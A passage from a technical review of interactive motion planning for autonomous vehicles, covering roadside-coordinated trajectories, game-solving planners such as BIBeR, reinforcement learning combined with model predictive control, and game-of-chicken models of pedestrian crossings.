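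The 25-metre radius also leaves little time to connect. A car approaching at 30 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop at a comfortable 3 m/s². If the roadside unit is close to the centre of the junction, the car has at most 1.6 seconds to connect and hand over control before it has to start braking. The measured delays exclude the time to set up the Wi-Fi connection.

In *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)*, Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues used a roadside computer to plan complete short trajectories for two research cars in ordinary traffic at a busy junction with traffic lights in Braunschweig, Germany. Each car checked the trajectory it received, followed it if it passed, and kept its own backup trajectory in case the messages stopped. The researchers describe this as the first time roadside equipment has directed cars' trajectories in this way on public roads.

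Their planner uses no learning. It simulates every vehicle forward with simple steering rules and the Intelligent Driver Model to produce trajectories for the connected cars and predictions for the other vehicles. The median time between a car reporting its position and receiving a matching trajectory was 49.1 ms, and the longest was 68.9 ms. No messages were lost in the controlled area, and the safety drivers and passengers did not notice the handovers.

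However, Mizdrak and colleagues tested in favourable conditions and never deliberately cut the connection. The traffic lights also largely determined who went first. A car can recover from scattered message losses, like those in the *SIGN-MAPPO* simulations, when the next message arrives, but it can't recover this way if the roadside unit itself fails.

*Communication-free Distributed Control Algorithm for autonomous vehicles at intersections* (Soltani, Levinson and Ramezani, 2025) avoids this single point of failure by having each car decide from its own sensors, with a rule to prevent deadlock. The cars need no radio or roadside equipment, but they lose the roadside unit's view around corners.

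## A game-solving planner that uses a pretrained predictor

Without a roadside unit, a car has to judge from its own sensors how nearby drivers will move, and recorded traffic can help with that too. Yu and colleagues used recordings to pretrain a whole policy. A car can instead use recordings only to learn to predict other drivers, and choose its own manoeuvre by solving a game on the road. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a planner, Bayesian Iterative Best Response (BIBeR), in *Driving is a Game* and tested it in simulation on nuPlan scenes.

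The learned part is LAformer, a neural network trained on 150,000 recorded scenes. It takes two seconds of a vehicle's movement and a map of the lanes, and predicts five possible paths for the next four seconds, with a probability for each. It predicts each vehicle separately, without using the car's own plan. BIBeR works out how other vehicles will react to that plan by solving the game during the drive, whereas Mustafa and colleagues give the plan to the predictor so that it forecasts the reactions directly.

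### Taking turns to respond

In iterative best response, which Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues tried at simulated intersections, players take turns switching to their best response until none can do better by switching. Suppose both cars at the two-car junction from the first section start by yielding. Car A takes its turn first and switches to going, which cuts its cost from 4 to 0. Car B's best response is to keep yielding, at a cost of 2, so the search ends. When both cars switched at the same time, they alternated forever between both going and both yielding.

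BIBeR applies this idea to whole trajectories. At each decision, it goes through these steps:

1. A rule-based generator called SPDM proposes up to 128 trajectories for the car, in its own lane and neighbouring lanes and at several speeds. The predictor supplies five paths for each surrounding vehicle.
2. The planner compares each driver's latest movement with its forecasts and updates its confidence in the game's forecast for that driver.
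3. Each player in turn, beginning with the car itself, shifts weight towards the trajectories that do best against the others' current weights.
4. The players repeat this for ten rounds.
5. The car starts to follow its highest-weighted trajectory, and the process begins again from the new positions.

When SPDM proposes a lane change, it accounts for the vehicle ahead in the new lane but not for those behind, because drivers behind can react to the car. Accounting for all of them would rule out almost every lane change in dense traffic.

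In step 3, a trajectory with weight $w$ and reward $R$ gets the new weight

$$w' = w\,e^{cR},$$

where $c$ is the confidence from step 2, between 0 and 1. The car's reward combines progress, comfort and a penalty of 1.5 for each conflict with another vehicle's path, scaled by that path's weight. The other vehicles' reward contains only the conflict penalty.

Suppose the predictor gives a 70% chance that the driver behind in the next lane will hold speed and a 30% chance that the driver will brake. If the car has put all its weight on merging, holding speed leads to a conflict and scores −1.5 (before a scaling factor). At full confidence, one round cuts the probability of holding speed from 70% to 34%, and a second cuts it to 10%. The game now forecasts a 90% chance that the driver will brake, so the merge looks safe.

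The other drivers lose nothing in this game by slowing down, so the game probably overestimates how readily real drivers give way. Only the predictor's starting probabilities and the confidence $c$ counteract this.

The trajectories never change, so the planner checks each pair for conflicts once and reuses the results in every round. With ten neighbours, it checks 7,525 pairs, whereas an exhaustive search like the one on the scale-model cars would have to try 1.25 billion combinations.

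### Updating a belief from what a driver does

A belief about a driver's intention is a probability for each possible intention, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities after each observation. With two possible intentions, the simplest way to apply the rule is to multiply the current odds of the first by how many times more likely the observation is under the first than under the second.

Suppose the odds that another car will yield are 1 to 1. Its driver then brakes slightly, which a yielding driver is four times as likely to do as one who means to go. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. A second sign of the same strength raises them to 16 to 1, or 0.94. If the driver then does something that is four times as likely from a driver who means to go, the probability falls back to 0.8.

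The calculation assumes that each sign is independent evidence, but readings taken a tenth of a second apart mostly reflect the same press of the brake pedal. Counting ten of them at four to one each would give odds of about a million to one after one second.

*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) uses this kind of update inside an online planner. The planner calculates the other driver's acceleration from the change in speed between steps, then raises the probability of the driver type most likely to accelerate that way.

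BIBeR's belief is instead about whether the game's forecast or the predictor's original one better matches what the driver did. It scores each with a bell curve centred on the forecast position. If the curve's standard deviation is 0.3 metres, and the driver ends up exactly at the game's forecast position and half a metre from the predictor's, the game's forecast is four times as likely, so a confidence of 0.5 in it rises to 0.8.

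If the driver's reaction doesn't match the game's solution, the confidence falls, and the weights stay closer to the predictor's probabilities. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the planner with and without this mechanism. They found that it kept the car further from collisions, especially during lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other measures.

However, the mechanism slows the shift in probabilities without limiting how large it can become. In the merging example, ten rounds at a confidence of 0.2 cut the probability of holding speed to 10%, the same as two rounds at full confidence. Confidence would have to fall to a few hundredths before ten rounds made little difference.

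### Separating the proposals, the predictor and the game

The nuPlan score for a scene is zero if the car causes a collision. Otherwise it depends mainly on progress, speed, comfort and whether the car always stays more than 0.95 seconds from a collision. The table gives average scores on three sets of scenes: Val14, with 1,118 mostly routine scenes; Test14-hard, the scenes where an earlier planner, PDM-Closed, did worst; and 30 lane changes from InterPlan. The surrounding vehicles follow either the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) or SMART, the traffic model trained on recordings.

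| Planner | Val14, IDM | Hard, IDM | Lane changes, IDM | Val14, SMART | Hard, SMART | Lane changes, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 66.1 | 63.7 | 67.9 | 62.4 | 54.7 | 45.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 75.2 | 61.6 | 89.1 | 74.0 | 54.1 |
| SPDM | 92.7 | 80.8 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 75.0 | 63.4 |
| BIBeR | 89.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 87.4 | 75.7 | 70.0 |
| BIBeR-CV | 92.8 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 89.6 | 76.3 | 66.0 |

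DTPP uses a learned predictor that takes the car's plan into account. PDM-Closed follows its lane at the best of several speeds. SPDM here is a complete planner that picks the best of its own proposals, assuming everyone else keeps their speed. BIBeR-CV first discards proposals that would conflict with vehicles keeping their speed, then plays the game with the remaining proposals.

Distelzweig and colleagues report that BIBeR beat the next-best published planner by nearly 30% on lane changes in SMART traffic. SPDM is the fairer comparison because it has the same proposals but no game. BIBeR beat it by 6.6 points, or about 11%, in the same traffic. In IDM traffic, the game added only half a point to SPDM's lane-change score, even in the better version, whereas adding lane-change proposals to PDM-Closed had raised its score by more than 22 points.

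BIBeR's 6.6-point advantage over SPDM comes mostly from safety margins. BIBeR stayed more than 0.95 seconds from a collision in 26 of the 30 lane changes, compared with 20 for SPDM, and this difference alone accounts for about six points. BIBeR collided once and SPDM twice. BIBeR made slightly less progress than SPDM (50.3 against 52.0) and drove less comfortably. Thirty scenes are too few to establish the size of the advantage.

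In a second ablation, Distelzweig and colleagues replaced LAformer with a network that predicts all the vehicles jointly, and the Test14-hard score in IDM traffic fell from 79.6 to 70.9. They explain that a joint forecast already commits every vehicle to one way of resolving the encounter, which leaves the planner few alternatives. The two networks also differ in design and training, so lower prediction accuracy may account for part of the drop.

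On a random selection of scenes, the score rose from 61.9 with no rounds to 89.9 after one and 90.9 after ten. The first jump is little evidence that the game helps, because before the first round every proposal has equal weight and the car takes a very cautious one. SPDM scored 92.5 on the same scenes without a game.

### When the predictor is wrong for the traffic

Without its filter, BIBeR did worse than SPDM on every test in IDM traffic. Its predictor, LAformer, learned from human drivers, and IDM cars don't drive like them. Over the next tenth of a second, LAformer's forecasts were less accurate than simply assuming that everyone holds their speed. A planner that solves a game using poor forecasts can therefore do worse than a simple rule without a game.

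SMART traffic suits BIBeR better, but that test has its own bias. Its simulated drivers come from a version of SMART retrained on nuPlan recordings, so they learned from the same collection of human driving as BIBeR's predictor.

The choice of traffic model affects other planners' scores too. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced IDM cars with cars driven by another learned traffic model. On Test14-hard, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while the score of PlanTF, a planner trained by imitation, rose from 60.3 to 73.4. These scores are weak evidence of how well the planners yield to pedestrians, because nuPlan's standard pedestrians and cyclists only replay their recorded paths, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark.

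Better forecasts do not always help, either. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SPDM, gave several planners the other vehicles' true future movements. On the full InterPlan set of 80 scenes, DTPP's score fell from 37.3 with its own predictions to 25.1 with perfect ones. The researchers conclude that these planners make poor use of predictions and that better proposals matter more. By contrast, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that replacing a driving model's wrong internal predictions with correct ones often improved the plan. Whether a better predictor helps seems to depend on how the planner uses it.

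Some policies that do all their learning beforehand score as well as BIBeR or better. On the full InterPlan set, Wu and colleagues' self-play policy scored 70.9, compared with 60.1 for BIBeR-CV. SPDM, which doesn't solve a game, scored 59.1 with 30 proposals and 63.7 with 60. BIBeR-CV used 28 proposals.

### Computing time

BIBeR took 257 ms per decision with ten rounds, against a limit of 100 ms. It used 172 ms of that before the first round, so cutting rounds is not enough to meet the limit, although two rounds gave nearly the same scores as ten. Distelzweig and colleagues expect a version in a faster programming language to meet it. Their separate timing analysis left out the predictor and the proposal generator. If these figures also exclude them, a full decision takes even longer.

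Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *SGTP* that iterative best response can run faster. Their planner for simulated racing cars tests many random control sequences at once on a graphics processor and takes 95 ms on average for several rounds. After the planner predicts its opponents' final choices, the car responds once more. This order suits a race, where nobody can be expected to make room.

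### Planning for several intentions at once

*Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, July 2025) handles uncertainty about other drivers differently, by treating each driver's possible intentions, such as driving fast or slowly, as separate players. Each player optimizes its objective averaged over the other drivers' possible intentions, weighted by their probabilities. The result is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best on average, given those probabilities and the other players' plans.

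Suppose a car's predictor assigns a 51% chance that an approaching driver will slow down. Crossing first carries no penalty if the driver slows and a penalty of 100 if not, while waiting carries a penalty of 3. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome crosses, while one that averages over both outcomes calculates an expected penalty of 49 for crossing and waits. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulated intersections, with the same 51% belief about two cars, the planner using only the most likely outcome crossed first and collided, while the averaging planner passed safely.

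*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) also combines a learned starting belief with an online game, and it found a similar weakness. When its planner relied on a single estimate of the other driver's aims, both vehicles sometimes tried to enter the intersection at the same time and then had to brake.

Huang and colleagues prove that their game is a potential game, so solving one minimisation problem finds an equilibrium. They solve it quickly with the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits a large problem into small ones that a computer can solve in parallel. Each player repeatedly improves its own trajectory and exchanges values with the players it might collide with, until the trajectories are compatible. The table gives solving times for three cars at an intersection, by the total number of possible intentions.

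| Solver | 5 intentions | 13 intentions | 25 intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLQGames, a general game solver | 254 s | over 600 s | over 600 s |
| IPOPT, a general optimiser | 1.37 s | 12.19 s | 62.47 s |
| Huang and colleagues, one process | 0.34 s | 0.71 s | 1.65 s |
| Huang and colleagues, parallel | 0.055 s | 0.102 s | 0.182 s |

The parallel version ran on a two-processor server with a separate process for each intention, which may be more hardware than a car can spare. Planning took about 0.05 seconds in tests on small robots moving at about 0.15 m/s, with a laptop running the system and only two intentions per robot.

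Huang and colleagues then ran 500 simulations of each scenario. At the intersection, the average closest distance to another car was 2.39 metres for the best-guess planner and 2.83 for the averaging one. Bayesian updating raised these to 2.87 and 2.95, so averaging helped much less once the best-guess planner could revise its guess. Unlike real drivers, the other cars knew everyone's intentions and played the equilibrium exactly. The researchers also name limited rationality and sensor noise as gaps in their model. They drew the probabilities at random in these tests, but a pretrained predictor could supply them.

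Their solver also handles contingency games, in which the car prepares a plan for each possible intention of the other driver, and all the plans share the same first steps. This lets the car edge forward without committing to going or waiting. With ten hypotheses about the other driver, the solver took 0.059 seconds, while an earlier method took 22.8 seconds. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) explains that the method assumes the car will know the true intention by the time the plans diverge. If the other driver is still hesitating then, the car has to replan.

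### Endless rounds and the wrong equilibrium

When players take turns computing best responses, they may never settle on a set of plans. *Autonomous Racing with AutoRally Vehicles and Differential Games* (2017) compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where each best response prompts another in an endless cycle. This cannot happen in a potential game if every response is exact, but *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that its planner computes only approximate responses, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies. If the search is stopped early, the car may be left with a plan that is not a best response for any player. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) notes that its turn-taking method has no lawful fallback plan in that case.

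BIBeR's reward has the form of a potential game, because the conflict penalty applies to both vehicles in a pair. That may be why the search settles quickly, after an average of 1.3 rounds in stationary traffic and 2.2 in left turns. The weights also concentrate on fewer trajectories as the rounds proceed. These results show that the search settles, but it can still settle on the wrong equilibrium.

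At the two-car junction, the player who chooses first gets to go. BIBeR always lets its own car choose first. When Distelzweig and colleagues made it choose last, performance dropped significantly and the planner behaved more like predict-then-plan. Much of BIBeR's assertiveness therefore comes from the order of choices, which makes the car act like a Stackelberg leader.

If two cars both ran BIBeR, each would put itself first and could forecast that the other would yield, as the two leaders did before they collided in the scale-model car tests. Distelzweig and colleagues didn't test this case, because they ran BIBeR only among other kinds of driver. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) treats the choice among equilibria as a separate step, to prevent two vehicles with different goals from blocking each other.

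BIBeR's game also only reweights the paths that the predictor supplies. If none of the five paths shows a driver speeding up to close the gap, more rounds of the game cannot add one. The planner starts afresh at each decision, so the next prediction may include such a path, but by then the autonomous car may already be partly in the other lane.

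## Reinforcement learning combined with model predictive control

BIBeR uses its pretrained network to forecast other drivers and computes its own manoeuvre while driving. Alternatively, a trained policy can decide how boldly to drive while an optimiser computes the steering and braking. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach at intersections without signals. It compares the combined system with the policy alone and the optimiser alone, then transfers it to a highway merge without retraining.

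### How model predictive control drives one car

At every step, the controller looks for the sequence of steering and acceleration commands that best keeps the car on its planned path over the next few seconds. The standard form, which Gadgil and Tomar (2026) review in *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles*, is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\Big(\lVert x_k - x_{\text{ref},k}\rVert_Q^2 + \lVert u_k\rVert_R^2\Big) + \lVert x_N - x_{\text{ref},N}\rVert_P^2$$

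$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k),\quad x_k\in\mathcal X,\quad u_k\in\mathcal U.$$

Here $x_k$ is the car's predicted position, heading and speed $k$ steps ahead, $x_{\text{ref},k}$ is the target for that step, and $u_k$ is the command. The weights $Q$, $R$ and $P$ penalize errors along the way, control effort and the final error, respectively. The function $f$ models how the car moves. The set $\mathcal X$ contains the permitted states, such as those inside the road's edges, and $\mathcal U$ contains the commands that the steering and brakes can carry out. The horizon $N$ is the number of steps predicted.

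Suppose a car travels at 8 m/s, its reference speed is 10 m/s, and it plans a single one-second step with equal weights on speed error and acceleration. It minimises $(8+a-10)^2 + a^2$, which gives $a$ = 1 m/s². The car ends at 9 m/s, below its reference speed, because the optimiser trades off speed error against acceleration. A constraint can't be traded off in this way, so an acceleration limit of 0.8 m/s² would reduce $a$ to 0.8 m/s².

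After carrying out the first command, the car replans from its new position, which corrects for errors in the model, such as not accounting for a slippery road. Rahmani and colleagues' controller replans ten times a second over a horizon of 16 steps (1.6 seconds). At the nominal speed of 10 m/s, the car covers 16 metres in that time, slightly less than it needs to stop at a comfortable deceleration of 3 m/s².

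### Why it tends to wait

In traffic, the optimiser also needs a forecast of where other vehicles will be. Suppose cars pass a ramp with 15-metre gaps between them, and a 5-metre car must merge with 6 metres clear in front and behind, so it needs 17 metres. If the forecast holds everyone's speed constant, no gap is ever long enough, although a driver would only have to drop back by 2 metres to make room. The objective also penalises waiting only slightly, because it covers just the next second or two.

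Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025), in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, measured how much the forecast matters. They tested several controllers, each in 600 simulated ramp merges with one other car, whose driver was cautious in half the runs and aggressive in the other half.

| What the controller assumes about the other driver | Merged in front | Time to finish | Computing time |
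|---|---|---|---|
| Does the worst possible thing | 1.0% | 5.85 s | 0.05 s |
| May vary, but does not react | 4.6% | 5.22 s | 0.32 s |
| Reacts, cautiously or aggressively | 24.6% | 4.93 s | 0.43 s |
| Reacts, and reveals a type when probed | 43.0% | 4.65 s | 1.15 s |

None of the controllers had a collision. At an intersection, the worst-case controller went first in 2.6% of runs and the probing controller in 48.5%. The comparison favors the controllers that account for the other driver's reaction, because the simulated driver followed the same formula they used to predict it.

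The probing controller needs 1.15 seconds of computing, 23 times the 0.05-second control step, so Qi and colleagues trained a small network to pick the simplest adequate controller at each moment. The network chose the probing controller in only 1.4% of steps, and the vehicle still merged in front 44.8% of the time, but a decision took 0.31 seconds on average. A policy trained beforehand can anticipate reactions with less computation.

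### Passing a speed to the optimiser

Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, classify combinations of the two methods by the role of the optimiser. It can act as a teacher during training, as part of the critic, or as part of the driving policy. In the hierarchical version of the third type, a network runs first and passes a few numbers to the optimiser, so a more complicated network does not make the optimisation problem harder to solve.

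Tram, Batkovic and colleagues (2019) had tried a combination of this kind in *Learning When to Drive in Intersections*, with a policy that chose which of a few predefined constraints to switch on. Brito, Agarwal and Alonso-Mora (2021), in *Learning Interaction-aware Guidance Policies for Motion Planning in Dense Traffic Scenarios*, replaced that menu with a continuously adjustable reference speed. Rahmani and colleagues, who include Brito, keep this idea. Ten times a second, their system does the following:

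1. The policy reads 86 numbers. They describe the position, velocity and heading of the car and up to nine others, plus six summaries such as the distance to the nearest conflict point and the time left.
2. It outputs one number, which the system scales to a reference speed. (The printed formula adds this number to the maximum speed, so the car could never slow down. It was presumably meant to multiply.)
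3. A braking rule checks for a conflict, assuming that other vehicles hold their speed and heading. If one is too close in time, the rule replaces the reference speed with one that falls steadily to zero.
4. The optimiser computes 16 steps of acceleration and steering, and the car carries out the first.

The policy probably needs to update its chosen speed often. Brito and colleagues trained versions that held each speed for one, two, three or four control steps. Among uncooperative drivers, these versions succeeded in 33%, 37%, 5.5% and 0% of runs, respectively. The researchers explain that holding a high speed for too long often ends in a crash, so the policy learns to drive too cautiously.

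The optimiser always respects the limits on acceleration and steering and the model of the car's motion, but it has no constraint to avoid other vehicles. The system of Brito and colleagues had one, which kept the car out of an ellipse around every other vehicle, but they switched it off in training so that the policy could experience collisions. Rahmani and colleagues object that the policy is then trained with a different controller from the one it drives with, so they keep their braking rule on throughout. Neither group tested whether this mismatch affects the results.

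Training used PPO for 4 million steps, or about 111 hours of simulated driving, all in the densest traffic. Combining reinforcement learning with MPC makes training slower because every simulated step requires solving an optimisation problem. Solving these problems one after another, at 38 ms each, would take about 43 hours.

The reward only slightly favors faster crossings. Each step adds 2.0 at top speed in the middle of the lane and 0.5 at a standstill, while arriving adds 20 and a collision subtracts 50. A crossing that takes 50 steps at top speed has a discounted value of about 91, compared with about 87 for one that takes 100 steps at half speed.

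### Results at the intersection

Rahmani and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per method at each of three traffic levels, which began with 2, 5 or 10 other vehicles, and more kept arriving. These vehicles did not try to avoid collisions, so some crashes may have been impossible to prevent. The plain controller used the same optimiser and braking rule as the combined method but a fixed reference speed. In the policy-only version, the policy controlled the car directly. Each cell gives the percentages of successes, collisions and all other outcomes, in that order.

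| Traffic | Combined | Plain model predictive control | Policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.8, 5.2, 0.0 | 89.4, 10.5, 0.1 | 83.4, 5.9, 10.7 |
| Moderate | 82.6, 17.2, 0.2 | 77.6, 22.3, 0.1 | 73.8, 26.1, 0.1 |
| Hard | 67.3, 32.2, 0.5 | 62.8, 36.4, 0.8 | 53.3, 42.1, 4.6 |
| All | 81.6, 18.2, 0.2 | 76.6, 23.1, 0.3 | 70.2, 24.7, 5.1 |

The combined system beat the plain controller by about 5 percentage points at every level of traffic difficulty. It halved collisions in easy traffic but cut them by only an eighth in hard traffic, where the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.053).

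The last figure in each cell combines timeouts, which occur after 13 seconds, with cars leaving the road, so the exact timeout rates are unknown. The plain controller's rate can't exceed 0.8%, so it hardly ever waited until time ran out, and nearly all of its failures were collisions. This test shows a controller that misjudges other cars, whereas the paper's title and discussion present excessive caution as the problem to solve. The controller may also have been slow, but Rahmani and colleagues report no travel times, so the test can't show whether the policy saved time.

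In easy traffic, the policy alone collided about as rarely as the combined system but often drove off the road, so the optimiser helped mainly by keeping the car on its path. The policy's off-road failures almost vanished in moderate traffic and returned in hard traffic, and the paper does not explain why.

### Moving to a highway merge

The researchers then ran all three methods on a highway on-ramp, again with 1,000 episodes per method and level. The policies were used zero-shot.

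| Other vehicles | Combined | Plain model predictive control | Policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 100% success | 100% | 0% |
| 2 (moderate) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 (hard) | 83.3% | 87.8% | 0% |

Both versions with an optimiser had a perfect record at the two easier levels, so only the hard level can separate them. There the order reversed. Every failure was a collision, 167 for the combined system and 122 for the plain controller. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

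$$\sqrt{\frac{0.878\times 0.122}{1000}+\frac{0.833\times 0.167}{1000}}\approx 0.0157,$$

so the gap of 0.045 is about 2.9 standard errors. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would appear about four times in 1,000 such experiments. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 7.6 percentage points.

This calculation accounts for random variation in the test episodes but not in training. Rahmani and colleagues report results for one trained policy, and a second training run might have produced a policy that merged better or worse. The gains at the intersection have the same limitation.

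The policy-only version left the road within a few steps in every episode, which Rahmani and colleagues take as evidence that the optimiser allows the system to transfer. That is true in a limited sense, because the optimiser receives a new path to follow on the ramp, while the policy's listed inputs describe vehicles and not the shape of the road. If the policy-only version had only those inputs, it couldn't have known where the ramp went. Gigaflow's policy, which does observe the road, drove on unfamiliar maps without an optimiser.

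### Why the learned speed may hurt on the ramp

Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to adjust its speed for traffic crossing from several directions, and that these adjustments disturb the merge. The optimiser follows its path at the reference speed and slows when the braking rule intervenes, but it does not choose among gaps, so the policy mainly affects when the car reaches the merge point. Driving a 50-metre ramp at 8 m/s instead of 10 m/s delays the car by 1.25 seconds. Traffic at 10 m/s moves 12.5 metres in that time, which can put the car beside another vehicle instead of in a gap.

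The policy's use of global coordinates may also have been a problem. At the intersection, a given pair of coordinates always marks the same spot, such as the point where two paths cross, but on the ramp it marks a different place. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) left coordinates out, training policies to adjust an optimiser's cost weights on a racing car using only the car's state and the next stretch of the racing line. After training on one circuit, the policies cut the total penalty on an unfamiliar one by 64 to 69% relative to a baseline controller. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the car was following a line rather than negotiating with traffic.

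The plain controller's fixed speed may also have suited the merge better than the intersection. Fixed settings can have a large effect. In the ramp merges of Brito and colleagues, a plain controller with a 4 m/s reference speed collided in 25% of runs when the weight on keeping that speed was low and in 46% when it was high. Part of the policy's advantage at the intersection might therefore come from a better average speed rather than from any understanding of other drivers.

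Running the plain controller at the policy's average speed would test this. Retraining the policy several times, with positions measured relative to the car, would test the other explanations. Rahmani and colleagues have done neither, though they call for experiments that isolate what the policy contributes.

### Why collisions still occur

The braking rule changes only the reference speed, which the optimiser weighs against the other terms in its cost function. In the one-second example above, a car at 10 m/s with a reference of zero would brake at 5 m/s² and still be moving at 5 m/s. A smaller weight on effort would bring the car closer to the reference speed, but no weight would make that speed a hard limit. The rule also relies on constant-speed forecasts, so it responds late when another car accelerates. If the forecast covers only 1.6 seconds, a conflict first detected 5 metres away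 at 10 m/s would need braking at 10 m/s², more than most tyres can deliver.

A true collision constraint doesn't fully solve the problem either. The table shows the percentage of collisions, then of timeouts, in Brito and colleagues' tests of merging and left turns in slow, dense traffic.

| Method | Cooperative drivers | Mixed | Uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser with collision constraint, fixed speed | 11, 10 | 22, 16 | 57, 19 |
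| Policy only | 3, 11 | 2, 29 | 5, 64 |
| Both combined | 0, 14 | 0, 30 | 0, 64 |

The same constraint was used in the first and last rows, yet the first row had collisions and the last had none. The constraint applies only while the optimiser can find a plan that satisfies it, and it covers only the forecast positions of other cars. When no such plan exists, the car brakes, which may not prevent a collision. The learned speed kept the car out of such situations more often, but it also left the car standing still, and nearly two thirds of runs among uncooperative drivers timed out. With cooperative drivers, in runs where every method succeeded, the combined system took 37.6 seconds, about 3 seconds longer than the fixed-speed controller.

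*Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Li, Liu and Chen, 2026) provides stronger guarantees with a more complex method. It adds chance constraints to the optimiser, which cap the probability of a collision across the manoeuvres other drivers might make. It also proves recursive feasibility, meaning that if the optimisation problem has a solution now, it will still have one at the next step. This addresses the situations in which the controller of Brito and colleagues could only brake. The proof assumes that other drivers behave as the model allows.

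*Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) instead uses a control barrier function to filter the optimiser's commands, which track the desired speeds and headings that a policy sets. Like the supervisor that Chen and colleagues added to their ramp policy, this filter is the final check on the commands, but it depends on its forecasts. The control barrier function that Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues tested at intersections often failed once the other cars stopped reacting.

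Computing time has no guaranteed limit either. The combined system took 38.4 ms per decision on average, within a budget of 100 ms, and the policy accounted for less than 1 ms of that time. Rahmani and colleagues report the average, median and spread but not the longest time. Reiter and colleagues warn that solvers for nonlinear problems of this kind often have no upper bound on their running time and may return no usable plan.

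## Yielding to pedestrians

Unlike drivers at a junction, pedestrians at a crosswalk have no car body to protect them, and the law usually gives them priority. They also move differently from cars, since they can stop within a step and set off without warning. Over time, they can learn how a particular kind of car behaves.

### The crossing as a game of chicken

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) analyses crosswalks as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. He argues that pedestrians usually give way today, even where they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or inattentive. An autonomous car that always obeys the law removes that doubt, so pedestrians can step out whenever it has room to brake.

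Suppose that a pedestrian loses utility $w$ by waiting and $C$ by being hit, and that the car fails to stop with probability $q$. Stepping out is the better choice when $qC < w$, or $q < w/C$. If waiting takes 5 seconds and being hit is as bad as 5 million seconds of waiting (about 58 days), the threshold is one in a million. Stepping out is then better than waiting if the car always stops, but worse with almost any human driver.

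Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, suggests that autonomous cars would be slow in dense centres, so people might walk and cycle more. Cities could respond by removing crosswalks, fencing off the pavement and fining jaywalkers, or by giving more streets to pedestrians. TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study* describes a third scenario from his work, in which some travellers keep driving themselves because it is faster.

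There is some evidence that people learn to exploit a car that always stops. *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) describes trials of autonomous minibuses in European cities. The minibuses stopped for anyone in their way, and after a few days some people began stepping out in front of them on purpose, about once every three hours. This was too rare to cause gridlock, and some of these people may have been testing the new vehicles rather than trying to cross.

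### A small chance of not yielding

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) asked how a car should negotiate with a pedestrian over who crosses first. Their model, sequential chicken, divides both paths into squares and time into turns. The car is $y$ squares from where the paths cross, and the pedestrian is $x$ squares away. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to advance one square or two. Each turn of delay carries a small penalty, and a collision carries a large one for both.

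The value of a position is the value of a small game whose outcomes are the positions that could come next:

$$v(y,x) = \mathrm{val}\begin{bmatrix} v(y-1,x-1) & v(y-1,x-2)\\ v(y-2,x-1) & v(y-2,x-2)\end{bmatrix}.$$

The rows are the car's choices, the columns are the pedestrian's, and "val" is each player's expected payoff if both play an equilibrium. Both players always move forward, so every game ends, and a computer can find the best strategy at each position by working backwards from the endings. When the car and the pedestrian are equally far from the crossing point, each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer to it.

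Fox and colleagues found that if position is the only signal of intent, optimal play must include some chance of a collision. A player who always slowed down would lose every encounter, because the other player would always go. The mixed equilibrium at the two-car junction in the first section also includes some chance of a collision.

However, this applies only if each side must sometimes go first. In another equilibrium, the car always yields to the pedestrian and there are no collisions. The car still makes progress whenever nobody wants to cross.

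*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) also made the collision worse for one player than for the other, as it is for a pedestrian. The weaker player then yielded more often. This prediction depends on the paper's own rule for selecting an equilibrium as well as on the payoffs. In the mixed equilibrium at the two-car junction, for example, the pedestrian goes more often than the car if only the pedestrian's collision penalty rises, from 100 to 10,000. The car's chance of going has to leave the pedestrian indifferent between going and waiting, so it falls from 3.9% to 0.04%. The pedestrian's chance stays at 3.9%, about 100 times the car's.

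### Law, ethics and milder threats

A car that sometimes doesn't yield at a crosswalk breaks the law in places like California, even if it hits no one. It would also have to fail to yield much more often than the arithmetic above implies, because nobody can learn from experience that a car fails to stop once in a million times. Even at that rate, Waymo's robotaxis, which complete half a million rides a week, would hit someone every two weeks if one person stepped out during each ride. People who don't understand the threat of being hit, such as small children, are the most likely to step out anyway.

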